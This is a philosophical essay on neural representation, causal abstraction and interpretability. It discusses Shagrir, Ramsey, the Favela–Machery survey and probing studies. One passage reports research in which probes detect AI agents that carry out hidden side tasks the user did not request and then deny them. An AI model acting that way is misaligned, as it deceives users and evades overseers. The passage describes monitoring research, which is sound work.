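The other reply is based on what surrounds the gate. Suppose Shagrir's three-level gate controls a fan that runs on any voltage above low. The fan runs unless both inputs are low, so medium and high inputs have the same effect and the device behaves like OR. If the fan needs a high voltage to run, it runs only when both inputs are high, and the device behaves like AND. We can use the fan's threshold to explain how either device behaves without saying what any voltage represents.

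Shagrir notes that Piccinini gives an answer of this kind, based on a system's causal relations with its immediate inputs and outputs. Shagrir objects that the same indeterminacy can return for the larger system. If the fan has three settings (off, slow and fast), we again have to decide whether to group slow with off or with fast.

Some mechanists then look to the wider environment. Suppose a gardener uses the fan in a greenhouse. If the fan's job is to clear stale air and the slow setting is enough for that, slow is grouped with fast and the gate computes OR. If its job is to cool the plants and only the fast setting does so, slow is grouped with off and the gate computes AND. Shagrir would appeal instead to what the voltages represent, as he does with the mechanical arm.

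The gardener's purpose, however, determines what is computed without anyone having to say that a voltage means "the air is stale". Similarly, a heart has the function of pumping blood but doesn't represent blood. Shagrir's argument therefore seems to show that what a system computes can depend on facts outside it, but not that these facts must be about content. A follower of Dretske might answer that the right sort of function is already content, but that needs a separate argument, and Ramsey meant his firing pin example to rule out that step.

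Mechanists can also refuse to choose a single computation for a system. According to Dewhurst, Piccinini concedes that Shagrir's system performs several computations at once, and holds that the context determines which of them best explains what we want to explain. Applied to a neural network, this means two researchers could attribute different computations to the same activations and both be right.

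### Matching an algorithm to a network

A two-input logic gate has four possible pairs of inputs, so we can list what it does with each. A trained network has far too many possible inputs to list, so researchers propose a simpler algorithm and test whether the network carries it out. Their hypothesis is about the steps of the network's computation, whereas fixed-point analysis describes how its state changes. Matching the network's final answers isn't enough to confirm the hypothesis, because different algorithms can give the same answers.

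Causal abstraction, which earlier helped to interpret the patch in the sarcastic review, makes the requirement precise. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if matching interventions on the two always give matching results:

τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm and i is an intervention on the network. The function ω maps i to the matching intervention on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's resulting state into a state of the algorithm. Intervening on the network and translating the result should give the same state of the algorithm as translating the intervention and running the algorithm with it.

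Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. It shows two pairs of shapes and asks whether the relation within the first pair (same or different) is also the relation within the second. One possible algorithm has three steps:

1. Check whether the first two shapes are the same.
2. Check whether the last two shapes are the same.
3. Answer yes if the two checks agree.

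A small invented network can solve the puzzle for circles (0) and squares (1). It has four hidden units:

a = max(0, x₁ - x₂), b = max(0, x₂ - x₁)

c = max(0, x₃ - x₄), d = max(0, x₄ - x₃)

output = 1 - |(a + b) - (c + d)|

The sum a + b is 0 if the first two shapes are the same and 1 if they differ, so we match step 1 with the units a and b, and step 2 with c and d. For "circle, square; circle, circle", b is 1 and the other units are 0, so the output is 0, meaning no. For "square, square; circle, square", a and b are both 0. We copy these values into the first run. Under the algorithm, the answer should change to yes, because both pairs should now count as "same". The network's output becomes 1 - |0 - 0| = 1, as predicted.

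With a real network, researchers make many such swaps and report the interchange-intervention accuracy, which is the percentage of swaps where the output matches the algorithm's prediction. They usually also want each step to have its own part of the network, as the steps do here, because agreement under interventions does not by itself show where in the network each step takes place (*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, 2026).

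Trained networks are rarely so tidy. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on this puzzle, no group of hidden units matched a step of the algorithm until they rotated the space of activations. The rotation is like turning the axes on a sheet of graph paper and reading a point's position along the new ones. It loses no information because it can be reversed. Any such reversible redescription is called an alignment map, and whether a network matches an algorithm can depend on which map is chosen.

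### What this leaves for representation to do

Geiger and colleagues replace Fodor's slogan "no computation without representation" with "no computation without abstraction". On their view, a system carries out an algorithm only if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the system, perhaps after a change of coordinates. This condition doesn't require the system's states to have content, and they leave open whether a fuller notion of computation would.

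If the network's inputs stand for shapes and its output for an answer, units a and b meet Harding's three conditions for representing whether the first two shapes match. They can even misrepresent whether the shapes match, for instance if we force both units to 0 when the shapes differ. On this view, an intermediate step gets its content from its place in the algorithm, and the corresponding part of the network inherits that content. A researcher therefore works out the computation first and the content second, which is the order Dewhurst wanted.

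But the inputs and outputs must already mean something, and Geiger and colleagues deliberately set aside how they come to do so. For example, in the usual wiring of the staircase switches, the first switch sends current down one of two wires to the second. If we stipulate that each switch stands for a person's vote and the light stands for disagreement, then which wire is live stands for the first person's vote. It carries information about that vote, the circuit uses it, and a fault could make it wrong. Without the stipulation, which wire is live doesn't stand for anything. So causal abstraction can help determine what an intermediate state represents, but it doesn't give Ramsey a reason to think that anything in the system represents at all.

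### Any network, any algorithm

A mathematical result threatened even the claim about computation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if we allow every possible alignment map, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task, under four fairly weak assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. No two inputs may produce the same activations in any layer. Every layer must have activations that would lead to each possible output. The network must also have enough room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

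This is possible because each input is assumed to produce distinct activations in a layer. A complex enough map can therefore use the activations to identify the input and compute what the algorithm would do with it. The map can then select activations that make the network produce the predicted answer. The algorithm can thus come from the map rather than the network, just as a sonnet "decoded" from a shopping list with a long enough codebook comes from the codebook.

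Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps, using three kinds: one that left the units unchanged, linear maps equivalent to rotations, and flexible non-linear maps that were small neural networks. On the puzzle about pairs, linear maps matched the algorithm much less well in the third layer of a trained network than in earlier layers. This difference, which seemed to show where in the network the computation happened, disappeared with non-linear maps. Non-linear maps even reached over 80% accuracy on untrained networks with random weights.

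The results for language models were more extreme. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on a sentence-completion task. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, for example, the model should answer "Juana". The proposed algorithm has an intermediate step that records the order of the names. Only the two largest models learned the task, but non-linear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. A model with random weights can't complete these sentences, so the map must have supplied the ability.

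This raises the same problem as John Searle's argument that even a wall could count as running a program. Philosophers such as David Chalmers had hoped to rule out the wall by requiring a system's parts to have the right causes and effects, including under interventions. The new result meets that requirement but is still trivial.

Geiger and colleagues argue that if a map tells us exactly how to change a network so that it behaves as an algorithm predicts, it gives us a kind of control over the network. On Woodward's account of causation, a causal explanation should provide such control. If we only want to explain one fixed set of inputs and outputs, they are inclined to accept that the network really carries out the algorithm. They add that the necessary changes may be too complicated for anyone to find or perform.

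### Explaining what a network will do next

Researchers usually want more than this, because they have seen only a small sample of what a network does. Geiger and colleagues describe a child who solves the puzzle when one pair consists of shapes and the other of faces with different expressions. If the child has learned the three-step algorithm and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the child should also be able to solve the puzzle with arrows. If the child fails, we should say that the relevant state represented sameness only among shapes and faces, or perhaps didn't represent sameness at all.

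Many of the suspicious maps fail the same test. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with some names and tested it on sentences with others, its accuracy was low, because the map worked like a codebook that didn't include the new names. By contrast, Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and others in which steps located with linear maps helped predict how language models would handle unfamiliar versions of a task. In one task, the model had to judge whether a price lay between two numbers, and a new version might give the price in Turkish lira.

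So it is useful to restrict the maps to those that pick out quantities the network itself uses, since these are the quantities that new inputs will also affect. Linear maps are a reasonable first guess, because a layer typically begins by taking weighted sums of the activations it receives and can therefore easily respond to a position along a direction. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the accuracy of linear maps also rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, whereas the most flexible maps did equally well from the start.

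But allowing only linear maps can exclude too much. Csordás and others trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols, and found that the networks stored a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the sequence in the vector's magnitude, which no linear map can separate. As of 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case in a large pretrained language model. Sutter and colleagues advise using only linear maps if there is reason to think that the relevant information is encoded linearly. They admit that otherwise nobody has a principled way to balance a map's simplicity against its accuracy.

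### Linear maps can mislead too

Allowing only linear maps can also exclude too little. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested a language model for an absurd grammatical rule that puts "is" after a masculine subject and "are" after a feminine one, as in "The woman next to the counter are". The model doesn't follow this rule, but using a linear map, they found a quantity that seemed to carry it out. Swapping that quantity's value between sentences about men and women changed which verb the model favoured.

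Two activations are enough to see the trick. Let g be -1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and suppose that no later part of the network uses it. Let n control the verb, which is plural if n is above zero. Both sentences have singular subjects, so n is -0.5 in each. Now describe the state by the sum g + n and the difference g - n instead:

| | g | n | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence about a man | -1 | -0.5 | -1.5 | -0.5 |
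| Sentence about a woman | 1 | -0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Man's sentence with the woman's sum | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | -0.5 |

Copying the woman's sum into the man's sentence increases n to 0.5, and the verb becomes plural. Gender appears to control the verb only because the map combines two quantities that are separate in the network. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature.

Addition is a less absurd example. To add 27 and 64, people add 7 and 4, write down 1 and carry 1 to the tens. Sutter and colleagues found a quantity in the language model Llama 3.1 8B that seemed to record the carried 1. Replacing its value with the one from a sum that needs no carrying should change the answer from 91 to 81, and such interventions often worked. But when they removed the two-dimensional space where they had found it, the model still answered 98.8% of two-digit additions correctly, compared with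 99.1% before. This is strong evidence that the model has another way of carrying, though it doesn't prove that the model never used the space, because models can sometimes compensate for damage.

A good match therefore needs support from other tests. Removing the supposed step should damage the ability that depends on it, as in Evans's test for tacit knowledge. The map should keep working on new inputs. The same direction should also both respond to the relevant difference between inputs and drive the output, as it did when Sutter and colleagues looked for the real rule that plural subjects take plural verbs.

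### Does the restriction bring representation back?

Sutter and colleagues concluded in 2025 that causal abstraction is uninformative without assumptions about how networks encode information. The tests just described concern causes, although a defender of Fodor's slogan could say that "encode" sounds representational and that content has returned through the choice of map. The tests show which quantities later layers respond to, what happens when a researcher removes one of them, and whether the same quantity has the same effects with new inputs. We can apply them to a network without deciding what its activations are about, just as we can find the fan's threshold without deciding what a voltage means.

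Content more plausibly has a role in determining what counts as a new case of the same task. A price in dollars and a price in lira have little in common as strings of characters, but they belong together because both are prices. A researcher who tests whether an algorithm generalises from one to the other relies on what the strings mean. Egan gives content a similar role, in which it connects a computation with an ability that interests us.

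However, the meaning in question belongs to the strings, and people assigned it. If a network handles lira as the algorithm predicts, some quantity inside it must respond in the same way to prices written in different ways. A realist will say that this quantity represents the price, and this argument is stronger than one based on a probe's success with dollars. Ramsey could accept every result and still describe the quantity as a relay that happens to respond to very varied inputs.

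## How researchers use the word "representation"

In his case against receptors, Ramsey assumes that many neuroscientists call a state a representation simply because it responds reliably to something. Favela and Machery, in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences* (2023), tested how scientists apply the word by asking them to judge invented experiments.

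### The survey

Favela and Machery sent 14,338 emails, and 736 people completed the survey. They analysed the answers of 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers. Nearly nine in ten of the scientists worked in the United States.

Each person read about four studies that recorded volunteers' brain activity as they looked at pictures of faces and other things, such as houses. The readers then rated six descriptions of this activity from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree). Three descriptions treat the activity as standing for something, by saying that it "represents", "is about" or "identifies" the faces. Two others, "responds to" and "processes", describe only causes and effects. Favela and Machery included the sixth, "carries information about", to see which group it would resemble.

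In three of the experiments, different people read different versions of the study.

| Versions of the study | Effect on agreement with "represents" |
|---|---|
| A single neuron responds to faces, or a whole brain area does | None detected |
| The area responds only to faces, or also to houses | Psychologists agreed more when it responded only to faces; the difference among neuroscientists was not significant |
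| The area merely responds to faces, or also belongs to a network involved in recognising them | None detected |

The choice of words mattered much more than these facts. It accounted for 19% to 23% of the variation in the answers, while the difference between a neuron and an area accounted for at most 0.1%. The scientists accepted that the activity responded to faces, processed them and carried information about them, but on average they neither agreed nor disagreed that it represented them. The answers clustered around this average rather than splitting into two confident camps. Yet a large majority of the same people said that cognition involves representations.

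In the remaining experiment, a brain area that responds to faces responded once to a house. Favela and Machery had predicted that scientists would call this a misrepresentation, but the neuroscientists and psychologists tended to disagree with that description. The philosophers were less reluctant to use it.

Favela and Machery conclude that the scientists' concept of representation is imprecise. Scientists seem unsure what makes a state a representation and what follows from calling it one. They may also use the same word for natural signs, such as smoke from a fire, which can't be false the way a map of a city can. An earlier version of the work, *The Untenable Status Quo* (2022), put the conclusion more strongly, calling the usage "unclear and confused".

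Another possible explanation for the middling answers is that the scenarios gave too little information. The scientists were told what the activity responded to and, at most, that it belonged to a larger network. Someone with a very exact concept of representation would also want to know how the rest of the brain used the activity, and might neither agree nor disagree without knowing that. The reluctance to speak of misrepresentation is harder to explain this way, because there the scientists leaned towards disagreement.

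The results also pose a problem for Ramsey, because neuroscientists who held the receptor notion should have readily said that an area responding only to faces represents faces. Egan took up this point in a 2025 discussion hosted by the neuroscientist Paul Middlebrooks, *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term ‘representation’?* She thinks neuroscientists do mean only a causal or informational relation. Machery replied that if that were so, they would have accepted "represents" as readily as "responds to". Krakauer suggested that the survey made people notice a distinction they ignore in their everyday work. If so, Ramsey could still be right about neuroscientists' papers, which the survey did not examine.

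### Reform, eliminate or understand

In 2023, Favela and Machery said that scientists should either make the concept of representation more precise or stop using it, but did not choose between the two. Machery has since become sceptical of reforming the concept, because scientists tend to ignore new definitions or gradually change them. Cao gave temperature as an example of a concept that improved, but scientists improved it themselves, and Machery noted that this took them hundreds of years.

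Favela and Machery's later work therefore gives more attention to a third option, finding out why an imprecise concept is useful. Favela compares "representation" with "gene". Molecular and behavioural biologists may understand "gene" differently, but a loose shared sense lets them talk to each other. Downes (2025) reports that Favela and Machery now call for an "epistemology of the imprecise", and Krakauer, in *Where did real representations go*, writes that they want to encourage imprecision because it helps researchers compare work from different fields. Favela still personally prefers to eliminate the word "representation".

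### Concepts that do more than sort

Andrew Richmond (2023) rejects the choice between reforming the concept of representation and eliminating it. In a commentary on Favela and Machery's survey, he points out that they only asked scientists to sort brain activity into representations and other things. A concept that sorts badly can be useful in other ways. For example, disinformation researchers borrow models from the study of viruses, and engineers have modelled traffic jams with the equations for fluids. Asking those engineers whether traffic is a fluid would not show how the concept of a fluid helps them.

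Richmond's *Experimental philosophy of science* (2026) extends the criticism to Ramsey, since a job description is also a test for sorting states. Richmond lists other uses of concepts, such as directing attention, suggesting questions and helping laboratories understand each other's work. A concept can also supply the framework for a theory. In 1699 John Craig borrowed the concepts of Newton's physics for a theory of probability, in which "motive forces" propelled "velocities of suspicion".

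Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, explains what the concept of representation contributes. He thinks it lets researchers project the structure of one subject onto another. Suppose that someone finds an unfamiliar computer on a beach:

1. They suppose that high voltages represent 1 and low voltages represent 0.
2. They guess that a certain circuit adds. Arithmetic is now a model of the circuit.
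3. The supposition in step 1 tells them which voltage should correspond to which number if the model is accurate.
4. They put in new voltages and check whether the output matches the sum.

Researchers have studied the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for calculating astronomical relationships, in much the same way. They use an irregularity in the Moon's motion as a model of one part, a pin that moves in a slot. When they disagree about which model fits, they describe this as a disagreement about what the part represents. Richmond says his point doesn't depend on whether the mechanism really represents the Moon.

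Researchers can study the toy sentiment network this way too. Someone who thinks of h as the reviewer's opinion will expect it to be negative for a sarcastic "Great, just great". But h is 2, so their model of h is wrong. They have learned something about how the network works without deciding whether h is a representation.

For Egan, content is a gloss that connects a theory with the ability it explains, and a different gloss would leave the theory unchanged. For Richmond, thinking in terms of representation helps researchers find the theory. For example, neuroscientists have debated whether a rat's place cells represent where it is or where it intends to go. The two hypotheses suggest different causal models, and recordings could favour one of them. Egan's view overlaps with Richmond's, since she also thinks that a gloss can guide research. But she is explaining what people do when they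 ascribe content to a state, while Richmond is explaining how the concept of representation helps them build a model.

Richmond's account defends the word better than it defends the claim that brains contain representations. Neuroscientists don't have to believe that place cells are representations, just as traffic engineers don't have to believe that cars are a fluid. Ramsey could accept this and say that the cells are causal mediators that a map happens to model well. But the account does give a reason to doubt that research would continue much the same without the word, because researchers would need another way to find their models.

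Richmond suggests testing his claim by giving groups of scientists the same task with different concepts and measuring how well they do. One group might read a representational description of a network, and another a purely causal description. If the first group better predicted the network's responses to new inputs, the concept of representation would have helped them, whether or not the network's states really were representations.

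### Ambiguity in an unfinished science

Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa agree that "neural representation" is ambiguous, but they think this is because the science is unfinished. The concept is supposed to help explain how nervous systems produce abilities such as perception and memory, and nobody yet knows what a successful explanation will look like. Such an explanation might refer to single neurons, to the dynamics of a network or to something else. Even the abilities to be explained, such as working memory, are imprecisely defined.

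One of their examples is the retina. If you press on your closed eye, you may see flashes, because neurons in the retina respond to pressure as well as to light. Scientists say these neurons represent light, since only the response to light has a recognised connection with seeing. In a brain area whose purpose is less clear, researchers may not know which of a neuron's responses matters, and they couldn't find out from a definition of "representation".

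Favela and Machery look for the benefits of imprecision, while Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa think scientists have to tolerate it whether or not it has benefits. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa still reject some uses of the word "representation", such as using it only for social or professional gain.

Their argument fits some of the survey's results better than others. If nobody knows whether the brain represents faces with single neurons or whole areas, it makes sense that this difference had no detectable effect on the answers. But more recordings are unlikely to reveal whether a representation can be false. Early geneticists didn't know what genes were made of, but they agreed that parents pass them on to their offspring. If scientists don't expect representations to be capable of error, they seem to lack a comparable point of agreement with philosophers.

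A commenter on Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa's summary similarly objects that correlations, however many, can't settle what something means, and concludes that neuroscience doesn't need the word "representation." That conclusion goes too far if Richmond is right that a concept can help researchers discover causes even when it describes them poorly.

### What Cao and Krakauer think is at stake

In the 2025 discussion, Krakauer said that a week on a neurology ward would convince anyone that mental representations exist, because diseases such as Alzheimer's take them away. But he criticized the way neuroscientists use the word "representation". He thinks that finding a correlation between neurons and the world does nothing to explain mental representations, and that calling the correlation a "representation" makes it look like an explanation.

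He gave the example of the stretch reflex, in which a muscle contracts after being stretched. Scientists seldom say that the muscle's sensors represent its position, although the sensors' activity correlates with it. When they find the same kind of correlation in the prefrontal cortex, which they study with more cognitive tasks, they are much more likely to call it a representation. Machery pointed out that researchers could check this by analysing the text of scientific papers.

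Krakauer's own standard is very strict. He described representation as "a conscious, overt moment of use" and said a memory nobody is recalling is stored information that can be turned into a representation. Machery objected that a map of Paris is still a map even if he buries it in his garden. Cao distinguished a memory in a standard format, which a system can regularly retrieve, from unstructured information that it could never use.

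Cao and Machery are more convincing here. A standard that excludes stored memories because nobody is using them would also exclude unread maps. It would rule out representations in any neural network that isn't conscious, however the network used its states. That requirement is much stronger than the one Krakauer and Ramsey have jointly proposed, which is evidence of "consumption".

Cao, who would let neuroscientists keep their looser use of the word, agrees with Krakauer about most of the science. She worries that philosophers will read about neural representations and conclude that science has shown mental representations exist. In a set of slides, she considers why researchers might need the word. It could help connect facts about wiring with facts about behaviour, or be shorthand for complicated combinations of physical states. She also asks whether it now has too many meanings to be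 helpful.

Her policy works only if people distinguish between the meanings. Middlebrooks said that many of his colleagues use "representation" merely for the shape of the neural activity they have measured. Krakauer answered by quoting a paper on such shapes, which said that neurons "represent the formation of decisions". The quotation shows how easily a description of a shape can become a claim about the mind, though one example doesn't show how common the problem is.

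### A separate concept for machine learning?

Cao noted that computer scientists call any activation in a deep network a representation, whether or not later stages use it. This is what Baker and colleagues call the information level, a standard that a state can easily meet. Perhaps machine-learning researchers have a different concept from the one Ramsey challenges.

Sprevak and Fallon report that Nina Poth and Annika Schuster, in a 2026 paper, reject the common assumption that representations in modern AI are the same kind of thing as those in cognitive science or in scientific models. Poth and Schuster argue that the AI concept differs fundamentally in what it implies about content, misrepresentation and use.

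Other researchers connect these concepts. *The physics of representation* (Poldrack, 2020) relates the neuroscientist's concept to the one developed in machine learning. *Concept and Feature Change in Scientific and Deep Neural Net Representations* (Votsis, 2025) compares trained networks with scientific theories. Votsis observes that both are meant to represent some part of the world adequately, and thinks that methods for improving one may help with the other.

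*Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) supports part of Poth and Schuster's contrast. In a scientific model of predators and prey, scientists decide that one variable stands for the number of predators and another for the number of prey. On some accounts, a model can't represent anything unless people make such decisions, and they don't make them when they train a generic deep network. More permissive accounts require only that people can use the model to draw conclusions about its target. The paper warns that these accounts may become trivial if applied to generic networks, but argues that a network can qualify as a representation if scientific theory has guided its architecture.

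The network that Radford and colleagues trained on Amazon reviews illustrates how the machine-learning concept could differ in all three respects:

- **Content:** an engineer can call its 4,096 numbers a representation of a review before knowing what any of them stands for.
- **Error:** this representation can lose information or be unhelpful for a task, but engineers don't normally call it false. They measure error in the network's output.
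- **Use:** an engineer can train a new classifier on the numbers, as the researchers did to label film reviews, whether or not the original network used them in the same way.

If researchers use "representation" to mean only an encoding, Ramsey has nothing to object to, because they aren't making the claim he challenged. His medical researcher who calls viruses "representations" avoids the challenge for the same reason. Much of engineering can concede this without harm. For example, a report that a smaller representation worked as well as a larger one could use "encoding" instead.

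The concession is a bigger problem when researchers want to explain what a network knows or believes. Landau and Keren discuss the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that different AI models are developing similar representations because reality has a single, unified structure. If representations are only encodings, the similarity shows that the models encode data in similar ways. The structure of reality might explain this, but so might similar training data. Concluding that the models represent the same reality requires an account of what gives their states content, which machine learning's looser concept of representation doesn't provide.

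Interpretability researchers are especially likely to need the stricter concept. *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks* observes that they take many of their methods from cognitive science, sometimes directly. Using a method doesn't commit them to the theory behind it, since a probe works the same way whatever its user thinks about content. But someone who uses a probe to argue that a chatbot knows its answer is false relies on the ideas of content and error, so Ramsey can ask what the probed state does that makes it a representation.

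Engineers' looser use of "representation" does not show that networks lack representations in the stricter sense. Othello-GPT's activations encode the board in the engineers' sense, and they may also misrepresent it when a researcher edits them to flip a piece. A researcher who wants to establish this has to meet Ramsey's job description challenge by explaining how the activations function as representations.

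## What interpretability keeps and loses without representational language

If eliminativists are right, interpretability researchers could stop calling internal states representations and lose very little. One way to test this is to rewrite some of their findings without the word and see what is lost.

Interpretability researchers already have a neutral term, "causal mediator", for an internal state that may or may not represent anything. In 2024, Mueller and colleagues classified interpretability methods by the kind of mediator each one studies, such as a neuron, an attention head or a direction. By contrast, Williams and colleagues point out that explaining a network by its "features" is already representational, because it treats internal states as encoding something outside the network.

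### Three findings rewritten

The example from probing is *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), which used probes to monitor AI agents. The researchers trained the probes on about 153,000 transcripts, half of which ended with a false statement, usually one that contradicted something earlier in the conversation. Some of the agents they monitored had hidden instructions to do something the user had not asked for. After each step, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the ready-made answers "Yes" and "No". In one set of tests, the best probe reached an AUROC of 98.7%, meaning a randomly chosen step towards the hidden task would score higher than a randomly chosen innocent step 98.7% of the time. The best monitor that read only the text of the agent's actions reached 97.7%.

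One could say that the agent represents its denial as false. A neutral description is that the activations differ between true and false answers, and that this difference carries over from ordinary conversations to an agent denying what it has just done. This leaves out the claim that the agent itself treats the denial as false, but the monitor doesn't depend on that claim, so its scores are the same and it works as before. The neutral description is also more careful, since the state is only a correlate until an intervention shows that it is a mediator.

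The steering example uses a natural language autoencoder, which consists of two modified copies of a language model. One copy turns an activation into a short English description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) applied this tool to Anthropic's model Claude as it wrote a rhyming couplet. The description of the activation at the end of the first line mentioned ending the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", rebuilt an activation from each version of the description, and steered Claude with the difference between the two activations. According to Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, the next line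 then ended with "mouse" about half the time.

It is natural to say that Claude planned its rhyme. The neutral version is that the state at the line break mediates the next line's last word, and that moving this state in a certain direction changes the word to "mouse" about half the time. This version keeps the state's location, the direction and the success rate, but loses the idea that the state sets a goal Claude could fail to reach. If Claude planned to write "rabbit" and wrote something else, either the plan failed or Claude changed it. In neutral terms, the state just didn't have its usual effect. Someone who only wants to control the last word doesn't need this distinction.

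As an example of circuit tracing, Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment by Jack Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers trained a more readable substitute to imitate the model and traced how the substitute's internal features influenced one another. A feature associated with Texas became active before the answer "Austin". When they replaced it with a feature associated with California, the original model answered "Sacramento".

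In neutral terms, "Dallas" activates component A, which makes "Austin" likely when the question is about a capital, and replacing A with B makes "Sacramento" likely. This description keeps the causal path and the result of the swap, but it seems to omit the reason for the result, which is that Sacramento is the capital of California. Researchers can still predict the result if they know that B normally responds to Californian places and leads to "Sacramento" in questions about capitals. "B represents California" then summarises B's usual causes and effects, as Egan would expect. Such summaries would help researchers keep track of many components.

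The neutral vocabulary therefore covers much current work, including predicting the effects of interventions, locating mechanisms, steering, and monitoring by correlation. It also suits the practical aims that leading laboratories have recently adopted. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems directly. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar shift at Anthropic towards research that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. But Lindsey adds that investigations of misbehaviour "often hinge on what a model was 'thinking' when it acted", and that question is harder to ask in neutral terms such as "component A" and "component B".

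### Mistakes and labels

Suppose a model answers "Sacramento" to the question about Dallas with no one interfering. Without representational language, we can still call the answer false, because the model gave it in English. An engineer can also discover that component B was active instead of A, and correct the fault. But the engineer can no longer say that B was wrong about Dallas, only that it was active when we would have preferred A. The mistake then depends on what we wanted from the model, which is enough for a repair but gives up the realist's claim that the state itself was false.

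Labeling a component is another problem, because a component that responds to writing about Texas also responds to particular words, and the label could name either the state or the words. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy" and, as it developed, came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. A purely causal description can list all three, but the list looks arbitrary until we notice that "diy" and "do it yourself" mean the same thing. An eliminativist can reply that this is a fact about English phrases, and that we can use it to describe the neuron without saying that the neuron itself means anything.

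Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, claims more broadly that neurons are much easier to understand than most researchers had thought. Many had concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron to save space. Cammarata treats the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation separately and calls them poles. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

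Cammarata says the 90% figure depends on how far one counts weak activations and on what one regards as "one thing", such as whether similar idioms in two languages count as one or two. It therefore does not mean that 90% of the poles have one content. A neuron's job can also lie in its effects. A neuron for the *Titanic* was often detecting that the next word would be "boat", but its jobs seemed unrelated because the tool covered only the preceding text.

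A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), describes neurons mainly by what they compute and treats similarity of meaning among the texts that activate them as secondary. Given a neuron's description, an AI judge could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers also removed neurons and substituted activations simulated from their descriptions. At high activation levels, this repaired 73% of the damage from removal that such a simulation could have repaired.

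An eliminativist can accept all of this, because a neuron can have one main job without being a representation, just as a firing pin does. Cammarata's claim makes the neutral vocabulary more practical, because it gives researchers mediators they can describe briefly without first training a second model to find them.

### Unfamiliar inputs

A short, accurate description of past activations may still fail on new ones. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026) responds to the Goodfire studies by noting that one purpose of interpretability was to anticipate harmful behaviour in unforeseen situations. Distinguishing the passages that usually activate a neuron from random text is a much easier test.

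Representational labels seem better suited to this purpose. If a component represents Texas, we expect it to respond to a Texan town that no test has included. The description "responds to these 500 passages" doesn't let us predict that. Richmond similarly argues that thinking in terms of representation helps researchers find causal models. But the label is only a hypothesis. Šekrst and Geld note that the OpenAI researchers who automated neuron labelling in 2023 acknowledged that their test couldn't distinguish a label that captured what a neuron does from one that captured a correlate. The researchers also acknowledged that a successful label might therefore fail on different data.

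An eliminativist can make the same prediction by saying that the component responds to text about Texas, whatever its wording. This describes what causes the component to respond and attributes meaning only to the text. So representational language helps less with unfamiliar inputs than it first appears to. Both researchers need some way of grouping texts by meaning, and both have to test whether the component's responses match that grouping.

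### What would make a state a belief?

The claim that a model believes one thing and asserts another is the hardest to express in the neutral vocabulary. A liar and an honestly mistaken person may say the same false words, but they differ in what they believe.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for an internal state of a language model to count as belief-like. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

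- **Accuracy:** where we would expect the model to have true beliefs, the state should mostly mark true sentences as true and false ones as false.
- **Coherence:** if the state marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false. It should also treat different wordings of the same claim alike, and extend to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French".
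- **Uniformity:** the same method of reading the state should work across subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use:** the model should use the state as one would use a belief. Suppose that it is raining and the model can recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, it should switch from the umbrella to the newspaper.

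Early lie detectors show why no single condition is enough. Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes that had been trained only for accuracy. The probes did badly on negated statements, even after some training on other negated sentences. Burns and colleagues looked for coherence instead, so they didn't need to know which sentences were true. But many other properties, such as being believed by most Westerners, are about as coherent as truth. Marks and Tegmark also found weak evidence against uniformity, since the direction of truth seemed to differ between positive and negative statements about cities.

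Most of these conditions can be stated in the neutral vocabulary. Accuracy, coherence and uniformity concern how a state varies with sentences whose meanings people have already fixed. Use is harder to restate. "Pushing this state makes 'newspaper' more likely" is a purely causal claim, but it does not explain why a researcher should have expected that effect. The researcher predicted it by asking what someone who doubted umbrellas would do, and could do the same for a prompt about gifts or stage props. The idea of belief gives researchers a rule for predicting effects in cases they haven't tested, which a list of observed effects does not provide.

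This argument supports using the idea of belief, which is weaker than showing that models have beliefs in the realist's sense. Herrmann and Levinstein choose their conditions partly because they are useful to interpreters. They call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, because a model could track the truth in a piecemeal way that would be very hard to measure. They also leave open whether any language model meets all four conditions.

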